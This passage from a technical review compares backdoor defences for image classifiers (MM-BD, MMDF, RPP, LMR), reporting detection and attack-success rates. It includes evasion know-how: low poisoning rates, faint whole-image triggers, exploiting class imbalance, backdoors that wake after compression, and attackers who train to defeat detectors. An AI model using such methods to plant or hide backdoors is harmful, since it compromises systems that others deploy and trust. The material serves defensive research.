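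A backdoor can be detected even when the poisoning rate is low. Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on an attack that relabels images with varying probability and combines several triggers at test time. With 0.16% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time and MM-BD detected it, but they tried only one model at that rate.

Whether the attacks MM-BD misses are too weak to matter depends on how often the attacker can try. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, gets a new attempt with every passing car. *RPP* states that no defence is necessary when attack success is below 50%, but even at 11%, an attacker who can submit different images needs only about nine attempts on average. At 65%, the average is below two.

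Some of the missed attacks were probably strong, too. At the 6% rate, MM-BD missed two of ten models, and attack success averaged 88.3% across all ten. For those two to average below 50%, the other eight would have to average almost 98%.

The last column of the table suggests capping the network's activations as a remedy, without waiting for a detection. Capping worked equally well at all four rates and lowered clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

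When a model learns a trigger only weakly, it still classifies some triggered inputs correctly. Those inputs have no large target-class margin to detect, but they also do no harm. The concern is triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class by a small margin. MMDF reduced clean-label attack success to 0.01%, but the undefended models had the same attack success and clean accuracy as those in the 25% row above, so we can infer little from this result about weaker clean-label attacks.

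### Faint triggers that cover the whole image

The chessboard trigger brightens every other pixel by 3 levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues compared the largest activations in each part of the network for clean and triggered images. A BadNets patch produced much larger activations than clean images did, but the chessboard produced only slightly larger ones.

A trigger can still have a strong overall effect by raising many neurons slightly. In the earlier capping example, a trigger added at least 8.5 to the "dog" logit through a single neuron, and the cap removed most of that. If each unit of a neuron's output again adds 0.5 to the logit, a faint trigger could add the same 8.5 by raising 170 neurons by 0.1 each, and none would need to come near its cap.

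MM-BD also had more trouble with the chessboard trigger on some datasets, even though it does not look at individual neurons. It found 6 of 10 chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-100 and 7 of 10 on GTSRB, compared with 9 or 10 of 10 for each of the other four triggers. The original capping method did much worse, leaving attack success above 99% with 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10. With 500 images per class, attack success still averaged about 54% and varied widely between models.

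MMDF works better because it measures how much the margin falls, not just whether the class changes. When the chessboard attack used a single source class, the average attack success rate was 58.0% with capping alone and 4.6% with MMDF.

### Attacks on many classes at once

When every class is a target, MM-BD has no clean classes for comparison, so the defender needs clean models instead. Using ten clean models and ten in which every class was a target, Wang and colleagues found that the maximum margins separated target classes from clean ones almost perfectly. The area under the ROC curve at false positive rates below 25% was 0.247, out of a possible 0.25.

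MMDF avoids this problem because it compares an input with clean images, not with other classes. Wang and colleagues tested it on models in which a trigger diverts each class to the next one. Attack success fell to 0.9% for patches and 2.5% for blended patterns, but only to 10.0% for the chessboard, where capping alone lowered it to 2.4%.

Spreading the poisoned images over several classes also makes a training set harder to clean. In the earlier example, 500 poisoned images made up about 9% of a single target class. If the attacker spreads them over all ten classes, they make up only 1% of each, and the defender has no single suspicious class to concentrate on.

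### Class imbalance

A classifier trained on far more images of one class than of the others learns to favour that class, which can then have a large maximum margin even without an attack. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with clean CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images for each of nine classes and a larger number for "truck". They trained some models normally and others with reweighted sampling, which compensates for unequal class sizes. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe.

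The MM-BD paper suggests that class imbalance may also explain some of the false alarms on GTSRB, where the test flagged 3 of 20 clean models in one set of experiments. MM-BD still detected the backdoor when a poisoned dataset was balanced to exactly 4,000 images per class, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which rules out imbalance as the cause of the backdoor signal itself.

*RPP*, published in February 2026, shows that imbalance also helps the attacker. The experiments used datasets with one large class and nine small ones, and the attacker relabelled triggered images from the small classes as the large class. On MNIST, where the large class was 200 times the size of each small one, 18 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 95%. A model biased towards the large class scores the correct class of a small-class image above the large class by a smaller margin, so the trigger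 doesn't have to change the scores as much. The poisoned samples also have the same label as the clean images that are most likely to have large margins.

Existing detectors became much less reliable as class imbalance grew. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate on CIFAR-10. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the large class has 5,000 images and each small class has 50. The BadNets attack in these tests used a chessboard pattern.

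| Detector | BadNets, ratio 2 | BadNets, ratio 100 | Warp, ratio 2 | Warp, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 58.3% / 6.7% | 32.5% / 6.8% |
| Confusion training | 75.1% / 12.6% | 0% / 14.0% | 92.5% / 15.7% | 21.6% / 5.2% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 23.6% / 2.6% | 0% / 0.2% | 60.3% / 11.5% | 10.2% / 1.6% |
| STRIP | 90.2% / 18.9% | 49.5% / 22.4% | 10.5% / 33.2% | 7.9% / 16.2% |
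| SCALE-UP | 95.8% / 44.0% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 85.4% / 21.1% | 50.1% / 24.6% |
| RPP | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 90.6% / 8.8% | 70.3% / 24.9% |

The paper's explanation is that many detectors depend on statistics of whole classes or the whole dataset. The large class dominates those statistics, and 50 images are too few to describe a small class well. The researchers used each rival detector's recommended settings without adjusting them for imbalance, so a defender who did adjust them might do better. Confusion training, for example, caught at least 94% of poisoned samples in its own tests on CIFAR-10, but only 75% of the BadNets samples here at a ratio of 2.

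### How RPP tests a single sample

RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. The defender briefly trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image three times, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change:

score(x) = average over the noise draws of max over classes k of |p_k(x) − p_k(x + noise)|

A firmly learned trigger should keep the model's prediction steady, so a low score is suspicious. The defender computes the same score for 100 known clean images and uses the sixth-lowest as the threshold, so the threshold adapts to the model. It was around 0.5 for balanced datasets and around 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, where predictions for clean images also barely changed.

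It usually takes more noise to change the prediction for an image with a large margin, so RPP's score is related to the margin, though it is not itself a margin. RPP should therefore also tend to flag clean images that are very easy to classify.

The first of the paper's two guarantees limits the average false positive rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the error rate the defender chooses and n is the number of clean images. With α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is about 6%, but the measured rates on four datasets ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. One likely reason for the rates above the limit is that the proof treats the clean reference images and the inspected clean images as interchangeable, although the model has trained on the inspected images and not on the reference images. Its predictions for the inspected images are probably steadier, so more of them fall below the threshold.

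The second guarantee is that RPP will detect any trigger above a certain length (the overall size of the change it makes to the image), but the printed proof doesn't establish this. It starts from a sample with a score below the threshold and derives that its trigger must have at least that length, which shows only that shorter triggers escape detection. In the experiments designed to test the guarantee, RPP flagged between 84.5% and 100% of the poisoned samples.

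On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, RPP caught 75% to 87% of poisoned samples, depending on the attack, and also flagged 11% to 24% of clean ones. It is more robust to imbalance than the older detectors, but a defender would still lose a lot of clean data.

### Private training and unusual training objectives

MM-BD detected the backdoors in all five CIFAR-10 models that Wang and colleagues poisoned and trained with differential privacy. This kind of training shrinks large gradients and adds noise to them, which limits how much any one example can influence the model and might weaken the overfitting that MM-BD relies on. The maximum margins of all classes fell substantially, but the target class still stood out from the other classes in the same model.

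Five detections out of five are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 48%. The models were also only 58.1% accurate on clean images, and stronger noise made the attack much less successful. For single samples, a margin threshold taken from an ordinary model would probably be too high for a privately trained one, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

False alarms can also come from the training objective. Wang and colleagues trained a model on clean data with an objective that also rewarded a large maximum margin for "truck". Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but MM-BD reported a backdoor with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They argue that no honest developer would train a model this way. Still, the experiment shows, as natural triggers did earlier, that an extreme p-value is evidence that a class is unusual, but not necessarily that the data were poisoned. This false alarm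 may not carry over to tests of single images, because the maximum margin can grow somewhere in the input space without changing the margins of real truck photographs.

### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Developers often compress a model before using it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them, and pruning removes some weights or neurons. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that has almost no effect until someone compresses the model.

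In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10. In one of them, the trigger succeeded 0.40% of the time in the original model and 99.99% of the time after pruning removed half of the model. Before compression, a test that looks at the margins of triggered inputs has almost nothing to find. A sensible precaution is to run the test on the compressed model exactly as it will be deployed. This applies to tests of whole models and of single inputs, and especially to MMDF, because caps and thresholds chosen for the original network may not suit the compressed one.

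Yang and colleagues propose removing the backdoor before compression, without detecting any samples. Their method, LMR, needs clean images equal to about 1% of the training set and works as follows:

1. The defender makes a copy of the model unlearn the clean images. The class that keeps the highest average log-probability is the suspected target class.
2. The defender retrains the model until, on clean images of all other classes, the suspected class's logit is at least 3 below the highest of the other logits.
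3. The defender removes the internal features whose connection to the suspected class changed most during this retraining, then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy.

Yang and colleagues report that the first step found the correct class every time across several models and datasets. But it selects a class even when the model is clean, so a defender cannot use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

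Across nine ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, LMR reduced average attack success from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. Across the three dormant attacks, measured after compression, it reduced average attack success from 99.8% to 0.7% without lowering average accuracy.

We can also learn about margins from this method, because step 2 directly increases the lead that a trigger has to overcome. Yang and colleagues varied the required lead in a separate experiment. The table gives the attack success rate.

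| Retraining | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Required lead of 1 | 69.6% | 83.8% |
| Required lead of 2 | 42.8% | 21.4% |
| Required lead of 5 | 36.0% | 2.9% |
| Required lead of 10 | 4.8% | 3.4% |

This fits the simple model in which a triggered input's margin is the trigger's push minus the lead, but part of the effect may come from other changes to the training. When Yang and colleagues required only that the true class beat every other class by 0.5, attack success fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 but only to 64.9% on ImageNet.

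If the simple model is right, a partial repair could make single-sample detection harder. Suppose a trigger has a push of 15, and retraining raises a typical image's lead from 5 to 12 without changing the push. The attack still succeeds on that image, but the triggered image's margin falls from 10 to 3, which looks normal.

### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who controls training can keep the target class from having an unusual maximum margin. Wang and colleagues built such a model to test the limits of MM-BD. The model assigned 96.0% of triggered inputs to the target class and was 88.8% accurate on clean images, two or three percentage points below normal. MM-BD's p-value was 0.34, far too high to flag the model as backdoored.

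The main drawback for the attacker was the training time. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for a complete ordinary training run of 60 passes. Less than 11 hours on one graphics card would hardly discourage a determined attacker. A faster version took 62 minutes but lost more of the attack's success. Capping the activations still disabled the backdoors in the faster version, reducing average attack success to 2.3%. The reviewers of *MM-BD* listed its weakness against informed attackers as a concern, and Wang and colleagues accepted the reviewers' report as written.

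MMDF held up better in its own test. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full control of training, knowledge of the defence and even access to the defender's clean images. They varied how much the attacker prioritised evasion over accuracy.

| Priority given to evasion | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, capping only | Attack success, MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
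| Low | 88.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| High | 82.3% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| Highest | 77.8% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

The attacker could defeat capping about half the time, but only with a model so inaccurate that a customer would probably reject it. MMDF kept attack success below 6% throughout. This is encouraging evidence that MMDF can withstand an attacker who tries to keep the activations of triggered images below the caps, but the test covered only that strategy and one kind of trigger, a patch. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with the chessboard trigger, which was already the hardest for capping, or try MMDF on the model that had evaded MM-BD.

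Both of these attackers control training, but other attackers can only contribute data. *RPP* tested two informed attackers of the second kind on CIFAR-10. One used a weaker trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples in a balanced dataset, but only 46.5% when the large class was 200 times the size of each small one. The other attacker altered some poisoned samples to make their predictions less stable, and RPP's detection rate fell from 90.0% to 59.7% over the same range of imbalance. Using a weaker trigger does force the attacker to poison far more data, since small triggers had low success rates when only 0.3% of a dataset was poisoned.

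### How researchers test backdoor defences

Researchers often don't test for failures like those above. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden. Most also didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, where false alarms matter most.

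Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks and four network designs. Defences that worked on MNIST often failed on harder datasets. On ImageNet, only one defence kept clean accuracy high while reducing attack success to nearly zero. On CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, average attack success was 80.0% with the incompatibility clustering of Jin and colleagues and 78.0% with SCALE-UP, both of which appear in earlier sections. Jin and colleagues had reported attack success below 1% in most of their own tests. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what some defences can do.

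These experiments did not include MM-BD or MMDF. The published tests of both methods are more thorough than most by the review's standards, since they cover clean models, informed attackers and running time, but they don't include the full ImageNet. MMDF's results for warps, input-specific triggers and clean-label attacks all come from CIFAR-10, because Wang and colleagues had difficulty making those attacks succeed on other datasets.

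The number of models tested also matters. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied greatly between runs for more than half of the defences. MMDF's results on datasets other than CIFAR-10 average only five models per attack.
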